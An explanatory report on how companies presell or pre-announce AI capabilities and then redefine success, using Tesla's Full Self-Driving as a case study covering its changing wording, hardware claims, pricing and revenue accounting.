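# Selling AI capabilities before they exist, and who decides when they have arrived

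## Why being paid in advance creates pressure to change the definition

Technology companies often take money for things their products cannot do yet. A customer pays today for a car, a phone or a software licence partly because the company says a later update will add something to it, and investors and business partners put in far larger sums on similar promises. Promises about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to concern abilities, such as driving or doing research, and people can disagree in good faith about whether a machine has them. In a *presale*, the seller takes payment now for a capability it will deliver later. A *pre-announcement* is a public promise, often with a date, of a capability that does not exist yet, whether or not anyone pays for it directly. In both cases, somebody eventually has to decide whether the capability has arrived. The test is the *success criterion*, and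 the party that owes the capability often writes it.

Suppose that a carmaker sells a car with the promise that it will be "self-driving" within three years. Three years later, an update lets the car steer, brake and change lanes on most roads, but the owner has to watch the traffic and take over when the software errs. The maker announces that the car is self-driving. The owner, who had expected to read on the way to work, wants the money back. Both can point to ordinary usage. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that engineers use to classify such systems, rejects the term "self-driving" because people use it to mean three different things: that no driver is present, that nobody in the car is doing the driving, or that a system performs any part of the driving. Under the last meaning, even cruise control that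 keeps its distance from the car ahead would count.

### The SAE levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued the standard in 2014. It replaces "self-driving" with six levels, based on who does which part of the driving. At Level 0 the human drives, possibly with warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, which is what people usually mean by driver assistance, the system controls both, but the human remains responsible and must watch the road throughout and step in when necessary. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and the human may look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 no human needs to stand ready, because the system can stop the car safely if something fails. A Level 5 system can also do this, and it can drive wherever and in whatever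 weather a skilled human could. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver, as the present-day example of Level 4.

Features at Levels 1 to 4 each have an *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed them for. Much of the room for argument comes from this domain. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, and a feature that only parks the car can also be Level 4. A company that had promised its customers "Level 4" without specifying a domain could therefore keep that promise with a parking feature. For this reason, SAE International asks that any accurate description include both the level and the domain.

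Levels are also "assigned, rather than measured", and the manufacturer assigns them. The committee saw no practical way to write a complete set of tests that would verify a level, so the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A Level 4 design counts as Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it, and a Level 5 design does not automatically drop to Level 4 because it meets one road it cannot handle. This is reasonable for engineers who need a shared vocabulary, and the standard explicitly imposes no requirements on anybody. For a buyer with a claim, though, the standard defines the levels without settling who checks whether a feature meets them.

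### How money comes to depend on a future capability

In the simplest arrangement, customers pay a separate sum in advance for the future feature, as Tesla customers have done since 2016 for the software the carmaker calls Full Self-Driving (FSD). Until the seller has delivered everything it owes, it records some of that money as *deferred revenue*, meaning it has the cash but may not yet count it as earned. Announcing delivery can therefore increase the seller's reported revenue without any new sales.

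Often the bill doesn't list the promised capability separately. The buyer pays more for the phone or car because an advertisement showed what it would soon do. Afterwards nobody can say exactly how much of the price was for the promise, so it is hard to work out how much to refund.

Investors also pay in advance, by buying shares at a price that assumes success, though they are not always credulous. In *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001) compared product pre-announcements with share prices and found that investors rewarded announcements that contained evidence and were relatively hard to take back, and ignored those a company could easily reverse. But a small public launch is evidence of a sort, so a company that needs to convince investors has a reason to hold one before the product is ready.

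A board can also tie a chief executive's pay to a milestone, so that the person with the most influence over the announcement gains personally from it. Two companies can write a capability into a contract as a *trigger*, an event that starts, ends or changes a payment or a right. The contract may not involve consumers at all, but the two companies have opposite interests in how the trigger is interpreted. Both have lawyers and large sums at stake, whereas a customer who prepaid a few thousand dollars has a small claim and very little information about what the engineers achieved.

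### The seller's choice at the due date

If the capability does not exist when delivery is due, the seller can finish the work, refund the buyers, or declare success under a looser test than the one buyers had in mind. A small model, using only invented figures, shows how this choice depends on enforcement.

A company sold a future capability to 100,000 buyers at $8,000 each, for $800m in total. Finishing the work would cost a further $1.2bn, and refunding every buyer would cost $800m. The company could instead relabel, announcing that its existing version is what it promised. Its lawyers estimate a 30% chance that a court or regulator would then impose a $900m penalty, and the company expects to lose $200m in reputation whether or not it is penalised. The expected cost of relabelling is therefore 0.3 × $900m + $200m = $470m, less than either finishing or refunding. If the chance of a penalty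 rises to 90%, the expected cost is $1,010m, more than refunding.

| The seller's choice | Cost if a penalty is 30% likely | Cost if a penalty is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the work | $1,200m | $1,200m |
| Refund every buyer | $800m | $800m |
| Relabel the existing version | $470m | $1,010m |

If the chance of a penalty is 30%, relabelling is the cheapest option by a wide margin, even though the penalty is larger than everything the company took in. At 90%, refunding is cheapest. Refunding becomes cheaper than relabelling when the probability rises above two thirds, the point at which $900m × 2/3 + $200m equals the $800m refund. If the probability stays at 30%, the penalty would have to exceed $2bn for refunding to be cheaper. More generally, a seller that considers only money relabels whenever the penalty multiplied by its probability, plus the cost of lost reputation, is less than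 the cost of the cheaper of the two honest options.

In this example, enforcement alone never leads the company to build the capability. It only moves the company from relabelling to refunding, because a refund always costs less than finishing the work. The company finishes only if doing so brings in additional money. If the completed capability would earn $500m in new profit, the net cost of finishing falls to $700m, and a company facing a 90% chance of a penalty finishes the work, while one facing a 30% chance still relabels.

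The refund row also applies only if the company has $800m to return. Sellers often presell because they need the cash for development, so by the due date the company may have spent the money. Without the refund option, relabelling costs less than finishing, however likely the penalty is. Even a certain penalty would bring the cost of relabelling only to $1.1bn, and the company would pay that penalty years later, if it still existed.

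Sellers can also ask for more time, which keeps the original success criterion intact and postpones the choice. But Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed their announced product launch dates and found that admitting the delay cut a firm's market value by 5.25% on average. A company that expects such a loss has one more reason to launch something by the announced date.

The model's account of motive is crude, since nobody in the company has to lie. If the promise was ambiguous at the time of sale, whether or not anyone planned it, honest people can settle on the reading that saves their employer $330m. The ambiguity also makes a penalty less likely, because a court must first find that the company broke its promise.

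*Definitional drift* is a change in the success criterion, made after the promise, that benefits whoever controls the wording. It can make the test stricter as well as looser. In another invented case, an investor may use a developer's technology until the developer reaches a named milestone, and the licence is worth $400m a year to the investor. The investor will therefore find reasons why the latest system falls short, such as failures on rare cases or a need for too much human help, while the developer will find the same system adequate. If the investor controls the wording, the test will drift towards being stricter, which an observer who watches only for lowered standards would miss.

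### What economists learned from vaporware

Disputes about early promises are much older than the present AI industry. In the 1960s IBM announced its System/360 computers long before they were available, and the US Department of Justice later accused the company of using premature announcements against its rivals (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2005, *Strategic Product Pre-announcements in Markets with Network Effects*). Products that arrive very late, or not at all, came to be called "vaporware". Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) found that 47% of 123 key software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995 came out more than three months late.

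Even a true announcement can reshape a market. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, analysed goods that become more useful as more people use compatible ones, which economists call a network effect. If buyers hear that a better system is coming and decide to wait, the existing system gains fewer users and becomes less attractive to the next buyer, so the timing of the announcement can determine which system survives. The buyers who waited may be better off, but owners of the old system may be stranded, and some later buyers would have preferred the old one. Farrell and Saloner concluded that the effects on welfare are ambiguous. Dranove and Gandal (2003) studied a real contest of this kind, between the video disc formats DVD and DIVX, and found that the pre-announcement of DIVX slowed the adoption of DVD.

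Farrell and Saloner's model contains only truthful announcements. Later researchers let the firm lie and studied when lying is profitable. In Bayus, Jain and Rao's model, a firm announces a product it may not deliver in order to deter competitors from developing their own. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* covers both this motive and the more innocent one of stimulating demand. In *Vaporware*, Levy models customers who do not know when an upgrade will come out. A firm that will release early tells the truth, while a firm that will release late gives a false date and takes market share from its competitor. The temptation to lie is greatest for the firms furthest behind. The seller's-choice model implies roughly the same thing, since a high cost of finishing makes the other options more attractive.

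The standard reply, which Fisher and his co-authors made in 1983 in defence of IBM, is that reputation keeps firms honest, because customers will judge the product when it comes and a firm that breaks its promises soon loses credibility and sales. Choi and colleagues built a model to test this argument. In it, a firm knows whether its coming product is good or mediocre, but buyers do not, and they must choose between buying an existing product now and waiting. If this happens only once, the firm's announcement carries no information, because the firm wants buyers to wait whatever the quality. With a second round, a firm caught exaggerating in the first will have trouble persuading anyone. How much that matters depends on the firm's research ability. A firm that is likely to have a good product next time admits when the present one is mediocre, to protect its credibility, while a weaker firm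 exaggerates to win the sale. Buyers cannot tell the two apart in advance, but they can discount what they hear, and in the researchers' earlier model, which had no network effects, pre-announcements always left consumers better off, even when firms lied.

This is a surprisingly strong case for early promises, but it rests on two conditions that AI presales can fail to meet. First, the firm must have a next round to care about, and a company that has staked most of its value on a single capability may not. Second, buyers must be able to compare what they got with what the firm announced. In the model, the product's value becomes clear once it is on sale. But a seller that changes the meaning of its promise turns a visible breach into a dispute about definitions, where reputation is a weaker restraint.

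### Why the contract cannot settle it in advance

Writing the success criterion down properly at the start is an obvious remedy that often fails, for reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. The paper is mainly about how to specify goals for AI systems, but it draws on decades of work about agreements between people. It opens with the legal scholar Ian Macneil's remark that "a promise made and a promise heard are two different things". Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps. It does not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, and read literally, it obliges the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

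Some gaps in a contract exist because nobody thought of the case, or because covering every case would cost more than the deal is worth. Others exist because no court could check the term at reasonable cost, or because the parties cannot describe the outcome unambiguously. A party may also leave a gap on purpose. If a seller knows that its system performs poorly in heavy rain, proposing a clause about rain would reveal the weakness and lower the price.

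Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's most ambitious promise, is especially hard to describe. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dates this wording to 2018 and lists it alongside other definitions. These include a 1997 definition, under which systems must be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, and a Google DeepMind scheme with five levels. The charter's wording works as a statement of purpose, but it is so vague as a success criterion that two honest judges could date the arrival of AGI years apart. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs, the hours worked or the wages paid, and "humans" could mean typical workers or the best ones. Economic value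 also shifts as machines improve, because work that software can do cheaply falls in price and then makes up less of the total.

One response is to use a number instead, as Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly did in the AGI clause of their contracts. The Decoder describes a threshold of around $100 billion in returns for early investors. A number is easier to verify, but it can measure the wrong thing, and people direct their effort towards whatever is measured. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), which explains the research that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström the prize in economic sciences, gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores and who may then neglect to teach creativity and independent thinking. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that weak incentives can be better than strong ones when part of the job is hard to measure. Similarly,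 a seller whose driving software must pass a test on a fixed route may tune it for that route instead of improving its driving in general.

Hart's part of the research starts from the gaps in contracts. If a contract cannot specify what should happen in every future case, it must specify who has the right to decide when the parties disagree. Whoever holds that right has more bargaining power and gets a better deal once the outcome is known. This shifts attention from the wording of a promise, where disputes over AI promises usually begin, to who controls that wording. In a typical consumer presale, the company drafts the terms, releases the update and chooses its name. Nobody negotiated that arrangement, but it lets the company decide first whether it has kept its promise, and a buyer who disagrees has to get a court to overturn that decision.

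Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe contracts that the parties deliberately leave incomplete because they expect to know more later. The parties either plan to renegotiate or expect a third party with better information to fill the gap. For a promised capability, that third party would be an *outside judge*, a person or panel independent of buyer and seller who decides whether the capability meets the success criterion.

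### When changing the definition is legitimate

Presales have real uses, and banning them would prevent some products from being made as well as stopping the abuses. They finance development for companies that could not borrow the money or would have to give up ownership to raise it. They also reveal demand. If 100,000 people each put down $8,000, the company has evidence that no survey could provide. If only 300 do, it can stop before spending $1.2bn. Customers who prepay may get a lower price or an earlier place in the queue.

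Customers who prepay for software carry a risk of failure similar to that of banks and venture capitalists, but they usually have neither collateral nor a say in the company's decisions. Banks typically take collateral, which they can seize if a company does not repay its loan. Venture capitalists negotiate for more say over decisions when performance deteriorates. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that incomplete-contract theory predicts both arrangements.

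Definitions, too, sometimes ought to change. A company that promises a capability five years ahead is guessing what it will look like, and may learn that the original test was unsafe or measured something nobody wants. Holding everyone to the first wording would then be a mistake. The first edition of the SAE standard, for example, used "driving mode" for the conditions in which a feature works. The committee later decided that the term was imprecise and excluded many of the relevant conditions, so it adopted "operational design domain" and explained why. For the 2021 edition, SAE International (2021) worked with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to clarify the line between Levels 3 and 4 and to define terms for remote support. The new edition is dated and names the one it replaces, so anyone can compare the two.

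Four questions help to separate a revision of this kind from definitional drift:

1. Who changed the wording?
2. When did they change it, relative to the date on which delivery fell due?
3. Who gained from the change?
4. Did the party that paid agree to it?

The change from "driving mode" does well on all of them. A standards committee made it, no delivery was due, no seller obviously profited, and nobody had paid for a "driving mode" and then failed to receive it. The 2021 edition may be more open to question. Under it, a feature is Level 3, not Level 4, if a remote human sometimes has to take over the driving when the system fails, and that distinction matters commercially to companies with remote staff. Under SAE International's rules, its experts act as individuals and not as representatives of their employers, which reduces the worry but doesn't entirely remove it.

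The invented company that relabels does badly on every count. It changes the wording on its own at the due date, without asking any of the 100,000 buyers, and saves $330m compared with a refund. Most real cases will be mixed. A seller may narrow a promise well before it is due, but do so because its engineers have privately said that the original can't be delivered. A change can also benefit both sides, for instance if the seller drops a feature that few people wanted and lowers the price to match.

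Whether the customer agreed to the change is the question that most needs scrutiny. Two companies that renegotiate a contract with advisers on both sides have fully agreed, even if one of them got a poor bargain. A customer who taps "accept" on new terms to install a safety update has agreed to much less. The test is whether the customer could practically have refused and either kept the old promise or taken the money back.

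## What Tesla sold as Full Self-Driving, and how the wording changed

Tesla started charging for Full Self-Driving in October 2016, when no customer's car could drive itself. On 19 October, having just upgraded its vehicles' cameras and computers, Tesla (2016) announced on its blog that all the cars it was now producing had "Full Self-Driving Hardware". On a call with reporters that day, Elon Musk, its chief executive, called this the "hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy", the highest SAE level. Customers could pay $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, a driver-assistance package, and another $3,000 for "Full Self-Driving Capability", which at first added little except a right to future software.

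Buyers were therefore relying on a claim that the car already had the right hardware and a promise that the software would follow. In a class action by FSD buyers, the judge found that the hardware claim stayed on Tesla's Autopilot page until August 2024 (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel*, 2025). Tesla changed the software promise much more often.

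### From "no action required" to "(Supervised)"

Tesla's 2016 order page said that the owner would only have to "get in and tell your car where to go". A page that the Internet Archive captured in January 2017 described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) includes both passages. The law firm filed it for David Waller, a Kentucky man who paid $7,000 for FSD in 2020. The complaint argues one side's case, but it quotes Tesla's pages and earnings calls at length. Tesla also told buyers that the release depended on software validation and regulatory approval. The order page gave no delivery date, so the dates came from Musk.

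Two years later Tesla took the option off its order page. Engadget's *Tesla shelves the full self-driving option you couldn't use* (2018) reports that Musk said it was "causing too much confusion" and that existing owners could still add it for $5,000.

Tesla brought Full Self-Driving (FSD) back in February 2019 with different contents. Electrek's *Tesla says 'Automatic driving on city streets'* (2019) reproduced the new order page, on which FSD included three features that had belonged to Enhanced Autopilot: motorway driving from on-ramp to off-ramp, automatic parking and Summon, which brings a parked car to its owner. Tesla listed two more features as "coming later this year": responding to traffic lights and stop signs, and "automatic driving on city streets". It told Engadget (2019) that the features "in their current form" needed active supervision at all times, which left open what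 a later form might need.

A customer who bought FSD in 2019 therefore got several working features and a fairly specific promise, while a customer in 2017 had paid for a car that would need no driver. The new list does only partly well on the four questions that separate a fair revision from definitional drift. Tesla wrote it alone, after missing Musk's target of a coast-to-coast demonstration by the end of 2017, and gained a product it could partly deliver at once. But new customers could read the list and decide not to buy. Earlier buyers had no say, though the new list didn't cancel what Tesla had told them.

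The July 2020 change is harder to defend. Current Automotive's *Tesla Changes Autopilot Feature Availability* (2019), which its publisher updated until 2021, records that "Automatic Driving on City Streets" became "Autosteer on City Streets". Autosteer was already Tesla's name for the steering function in its basic driver-assistance package. A car that steers through town while the owner watches the road easily fits the new label, but fits the old one only on a generous reading. Tesla made the change on its own, about six months after the promised "later this year" had passed and before customers had the feature. It benefited from the easier test and did not ask the people who had already paid. It's possible that an engineer wanted a more accurate name, but the four questions don't depend on motive, and on all of them the change looks like definitional drift.

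In November 2020, Tesla's lawyers told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the feature kept the car firmly at Level 2, and in December they wrote that no FSD feature made the car autonomous. That month, Musk told Business Insider that he was "extremely confident" of reaching Level 5 in 2021.

Tesla's marketing from May 2021 again described a system designed for trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). This ambitious description appeared alongside the modest feature list, and a buyer could reasonably have relied on either.

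Meanwhile Tesla was releasing the city-driving software to a growing group of owners as "FSD Beta". Software companies use "beta" for a version that is still in testing, so the label at least implied that a finished version would follow. In 2024, after the California regulator had accused it of misleading advertising, Tesla adopted the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". This was a clear improvement for people buying that year, because the name now stated the human's job. It was less welcome to people who had bought in 2017, because the new name no longer implied that a finished version was coming. Software that needs supervision is already a complete "Supervised" product. If Tesla were to treat the new name as settling its old promise, that would be definitional drift for those earlier customers.

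In October 2026 Tesla renamed the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe, after Germany had called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). American customers still see "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

| Date | Price | What Tesla promised or described | What the human had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to early 2017 | $3,000, plus $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot | "full self-driving in almost all circumstances" | Nothing, once Tesla had validated the software and regulators had approved it |
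| February 2019 | $5,000, plus $3,000 for Autopilot | Motorway driving, parking and Summon; "automatic driving on city streets" later that year | Supervise the features available so far |
| July 2020 | $8,000 | "Autosteer on City Streets" | Supervise and respond to errors, as Tesla's lawyers told California that November |
| May 2021 | $10,000 | A system "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" | Nothing, according to the description; supervise, in practice |
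| September 2022 | $15,000 | FSD Beta, with driving on city streets | Supervise |
| 2024 | One payment or a monthly subscription | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | Supervise, as the name now stated |
| October 2026 | Monthly subscription only | The same name in the US; "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe | Supervise, and remain responsible at all times |

### A rising price and a receding date

The rise from $3,000 to $15,000 overstates how much the price of FSD increased, because buyers in 2016 also needed Enhanced Autopilot, which brought the total to $8,000. The total was lowest in April 2019, when Tesla made basic Autopilot standard on most models and charged $5,000 for FSD. The price then rose to $6,000 in May, $7,000 in November, $8,000 in July 2020 and $10,000 that October. In September 2022 Tesla raised it from $12,000 to $15,000, three times the April 2019 price.

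Musk had told customers in May 2020 that the price would keep rising as the software came closer to full self-driving with regulatory approval, at which point it would probably be worth more than $100,000. The expected increases gave Tesla's customers a reason not to wait, which customers in the vaporware models did not have. InsideEVs (2019) described the choice as paying $7,000 now to avoid paying more later, and observed that with two months of 2019 left, the order page still listed city driving as coming "later this year". A rising price also looks like evidence of progress, although Tesla could raise it whenever it liked. FSD gained features between 2019 and 2022, but the human's legal role stayed the same.

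Musk's predicted dates also moved. In June 2016 he said that complete autonomy was less than two years away. In April 2019 he expected people to stop touching the wheel around the second quarter of 2020, and said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road that year. In January 2021 he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human by the end of the year. Most of these statements mentioned regulators, but they presented the technology as nearly finished. According to a March 2021 DMV memo quoted in Waller's complaint, however, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, CJ Moore, told officials that Musk's tweet about Level 5 did "not match engineering reality".

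Musk also weakened his test for success. In February 2019 he said he was certain that FSD would be "feature complete" that year, meaning that the car would find its owner in a car park and drive all the way to the destination without an intervention. In January 2020, about a month after the deadline, he used "feature complete" to mean only that the car had "some chance" of getting from home to work without one. That is a very different product, because a car that only sometimes completes a journey by itself needs a driver on every trip. Customers had no part in the change. Musk's new definition was a remark on an earnings call and not a contract term, but his public statements were a large part of Tesla's advertising.

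### The cars that cannot do it

Tesla calls its successive sets of cameras and computers Hardware 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. The 2016 claim was about Hardware 2. Even on that first call, Musk compared upgrading the older Hardware 1 cars to a spinal cord transplant and ruled it out, because he saw no practical way to add seven cameras and new wiring to every car.

Tesla introduced Hardware 3, which had a faster computer, in April 2019, and Musk again said that cars in production had everything they needed except the software. When Hardware 4 arrived in January 2023, he accepted on a call that Hardware 3 "will not be as good", but thought it could still be two or three times as safe as a human driver and that owners would not need an upgrade. Tesla had a strong commercial reason to hope that they wouldn't. Musk said on the same call that it could sell FSD for millions of existing cars at "essentially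 100% gross margin", which would not be true if each car first needed a new computer.

Elon Musk changed his position on Hardware 3 in two steps. In January 2025 he said that Tesla would have to replace the Hardware 3 computer for people who had bought FSD, that this would be "painful and difficult", and that he was rather glad so few had bought it. On 22 April 2026 he said that Hardware 3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". He added that the cameras would have to be replaced too, and that Tesla would need small factories in big cities because service centres would be too slow.

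This affects nearly everyone who bought FSD with a new car before 2023, including those who ordered at the highest price, $15,000, in the autumn of 2022. Those buyers got cars with Hardware 3 because Hardware 4 did not yet exist.

What these owners will receive is still unclear. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla was "going to have to" upgrade them, while in April 2026 he spoke of "offering" the ability to upgrade, which could mean that owners pay. That may be reading too much into a spoken answer, but owners noticed the difference. Before the earnings call of October 2026, the shareholders' fifth-ranked question was when owners would learn whether the upgrade was free. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla answered lower-ranked questions but not this one, and that nobody mentioned Hardware 3 during the call. Migliaccio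 & Rathod wrote in June 2026 that Tesla had not begun the retrofits. A reduced software version for Hardware 3, called v14 Lite, may improve the supervised product, but Musk has said that no software will make these cars drive unsupervised.

The four questions fit this case less neatly because Tesla withdrew the hardware claim more than it reworded it. Admitting the error was better than redefining "hardware", but the admission came nearly ten years after the first sales, and on its own it gives buyers neither the promised capability nor their money back.

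### Moving the promise to a new car

Tesla has occasionally let owners move FSD to a new Tesla. Under Tesla's *Full Self-Driving Capability Transfer Agreement* from early 2024, an owner gave up FSD on the old car and received it free on a new one if the new car was delivered between 4 February and 31 March. Tesla did not guarantee delivery in time.

An owner with Hardware 3 can get a more capable computer through a transfer, but that means buying another car from the company that has not yet delivered what it promised for the first. The owner may have bought "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2019, while the product transferred in 2026 was "FSD (Supervised)". It is open to argument whether the older promise still applies after the transfer.

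At the start of 2026, owners had to take delivery by 31 March to transfer Full Self-Driving. On 20 January Tesla changed the terms to require only an order by that date, but it later restored the delivery requirement. Wright (2026), in *Tesla Changes Course, Again, On Full-Self Drive Transfer By March 31*, noted that the looser terms coincided with strong orders for a cheaper version of Tesla's Cybertruck pickup, which would not reach customers until the summer. Tesla offered full refunds to these buyers, who had ordered under the looser terms but would take delivery under the stricter ones. The refunds included the $250 order fee that Tesla normally keeps.

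Tesla made both changes alone, shortly before the deadline. The first helped customers and probably helped sales that quarter. The second took the benefit away from people who had acted on it, but they could cancel and be no worse off than before. Tesla did not offer that to its 2016 buyers when it changed the feature list. The refund covered the car order but not the original payment for FSD. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfer Program* now lists the scheme as closed.

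### Why the end of outright sales matters

On 14 February 2026 Tesla stopped selling FSD outright and offered it only by monthly subscription. Tesla had offered subscriptions since July 2021, initially at $199 a month for most cars, when buying FSD outright cost $10,000. At those prices, buying became cheaper than subscribing only after about 50 months. A customer who bought outright in 2021 was therefore either planning to keep the car for more than four years or paying extra for what FSD would become.

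A subscriber pays for the functions available that month, and can cancel if unsupervised driving never arrives, without having paid for it in advance. But the subscriber hasn't locked in an early price, so Tesla can charge more if it does arrive. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving Capability Subscriptions*, a page for the United Arab Emirates, describes help with lane changes, parking and complex environments, and warns that features vary with the car's hardware, software version and local approvals. A customer can check this present service during the first month.

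Tesla has ended its presale of unsupervised driving. The change does reasonably well on the four questions because it applies to new customers, who can see what they are getting and leave when they like. Tesla also benefits, because it no longer adds to the number of people who have prepaid for unsupervised driving. The change also matters for its revenue accounting and for Musk's 2025 pay award. It does not alter the claims of earlier buyers. Some subscribers may also have claims if they chose the car because of what Tesla said about its hardware. The US District Court for the Northern District of California certified classes that include people who subscribed before August 2024.

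### What Tesla delivered, and what owners can do now

Tesla can reasonably argue that it kept a good part of its promise. Musk said in 2016 that features would arrive in stages, and that the new cars would at first do less than the old ones. Owners then received Smart Summon in 2019, traffic-light control in 2020 and city driving over the following two years. The software has also become much better. In 2022 Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, compared its decisions to those of a 14-year-old with a week of driving lessons, while TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes people who now rarely drive themselves. Throughout, Tesla told buyers in its order pages, manuals and contracts that the current features needed a driver.

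This defence works best against buyers who bought from 2019 onwards and cared mainly about the listed features. A car that drives through town under supervision is close to what Tesla promised in the 2019 list, though it came late. The defence works less well against people who bought in 2016 and 2017, when Tesla promised them a car that needed no action from them. The warnings don't help much with the hardware claim either. Tesla warned that the software was unfinished and that regulators had to approve it, but a buyer could believe this and still expect the computer in the car to be good enough.

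As of late October 2026, no private owner can use FSD without supervising it. In the US it steers, brakes, changes lanes and handles city streets, but it remains a Level 2 system, so the driver is responsible even when the software does nearly all the driving. Tesla said that private customers might receive its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, by the end of the year, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, pointed out that they would have no way to use it.

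Tesla's latest target for unsupervised driving in customers' cars is the second quarter of 2027. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said on the October earnings call that the software would come with version 15. According to *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026), he described owners adding their cars to the Tesla-managed robotaxi fleet, which operates in parts of six US metropolitan areas. As he described it, a privately owned car would drive itself only inside those zones.

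That would be a real technical achievement, but far narrower than what Tesla offered in 2016. In SAE terms, it would be Level 4 in a small operational design domain, whereas Musk had promised Level 5. Elluswamy presented it as a first step, so Tesla has not yet claimed that it would fulfill the original promise. If Tesla does make that claim, it will have narrowed the test on its own, without asking the buyers, a decade after taking their money. Even then, owners with Hardware 3 could not take part unless Tesla first replaced their computers and cameras.

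## How Tesla's revenue and its chief executive's pay depend on what counts as FSD

Tesla's reported revenue and Elon Musk's pay already depend on how much FSD the company has delivered, although customers are still waiting for unsupervised driving. An accounting standard determines when Tesla may count customers' prepayments as revenue, and a pay award that shareholders approved in November 2025 lets Musk earn shares based partly on how many people have FSD. Software that a human has to supervise can count as FSD for both purposes.

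### How a release turns old payments into revenue

American companies follow a standard called ASC 606, which governs when money from customers becomes revenue. A company first identifies the contract and the separate promises in it, which the standard calls performance obligations. It then works out the total price and divides it among the promises in proportion to what each would sell for on its own. Each portion becomes revenue only when the company keeps the corresponding promise. Until then, the company records it as deferred revenue, which is a liability.

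Suppose a carmaker sells a car and a driving package together for $45,000. The package contains parking and motorway features that work immediately, a city-driving feature that will come later, and nine years of software upkeep. Sold separately, the car and the parts of the package would cost $50,000 in total, so the company takes 10% off the price of each.

| Promise | Price if sold separately | Share of the $45,000 | When it becomes revenue |
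|---|---|---|---|
| The car | $40,000 | $36,000 | When the customer collects the car |
| Parking and motorway features | $4,000 | $3,600 | When the customer collects the car |
| City driving | $5,000 | $4,500 | When the company releases the feature |
| Software upkeep | $1,000 | $900 | $100 a year for nine years |

On the day the customer collects the car, the company records $39,600 as revenue and defers $5,400. Two years later, it adds city driving to the car through a software update and immediately records $4,500 of the deferred amount as revenue, though the customer pays nothing more. The company has probably already expensed most of the development cost, so nearly all of the $4,500 is profit. With 100,000 such cars, one software release adds $450m to that quarter's revenue.

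The result depends on exactly what the company promised. A version that the owner must supervise may well fulfil a promise of "city driving", but it would not fulfil a promise of a car that crosses a city with nobody watching, and the $4,500 would stay deferred. ASC 606 does not specify which reading is right for a particular product, so the company makes that judgement and its auditors review it. The company also has to estimate a price for the unfinished feature, because nobody sells it on its own. Attributing more of the total price to features that already work lets the company recognise more of the revenue earlier.

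In its annual report, Tesla (2025) says it owes these customers access to "FSD (Supervised) features" and their upkeep. It recognises revenue for the features when it delivers the functionality, and for the upkeep over time. It estimates a separate price for each by considering its own costs, what other companies charge for similar options, and other available information.

Tesla therefore treats FSD as a set of features and can record revenue as it releases each one. This approach fits the itemised list it has sold since 2019 better than the broader promise it made in 2016. In its annual report, Tesla does not disclose how much revenue from those early buyers, if any, it is still deferring because of that promise.

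### The deferred balance and three releases

Tesla's published figure for deferred revenue covers FSD together with internet connectivity, free charging at its Supercharger stations and general software updates, so outsiders can't work out how much belongs to FSD. The total was $3.54bn at the end of 2023, $3.60bn a year later and $3.87bn at the end of 2025. During 2025 Tesla added $1.08bn from new sales and recognised $956m as revenue, and adjustments to older contracts made up the rest of the change. It expected to recognise $904m of the balance in 2026. Some of that doesn't depend on releasing new features, because Tesla recognises revenue from connectivity and upkeep as time passes.

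Bloomberg's *Tesla's Self-Driving Software Is a Perpetual Revenue Letdown* (2024) contrasted this nearly flat balance with Musk's claims about commercialising self-driving. The contrast is partly fair, but new sales add to the balance as Tesla recognises revenue it had deferred, so the total can stay flat despite real progress. Still, Tesla's accounts give no sign that it has ever treated the whole FSD promise as complete and recognised all the revenue it had deferred for undelivered features.

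Tesla has instead recognised FSD revenue in parts. In the third quarter of 2019 it recorded about $30m after releasing Smart Summon, which required the owner to keep the car in view and be ready to stop it. In the fourth quarter of 2022 it recorded $324m when it opened FSD Beta to everyone in the United States and Canada who had paid for FSD. In the third quarter of 2024 it recorded $326m for bringing FSD (Supervised) to the Cybertruck and for releasing an improved summoning feature, Actually Smart Summon.

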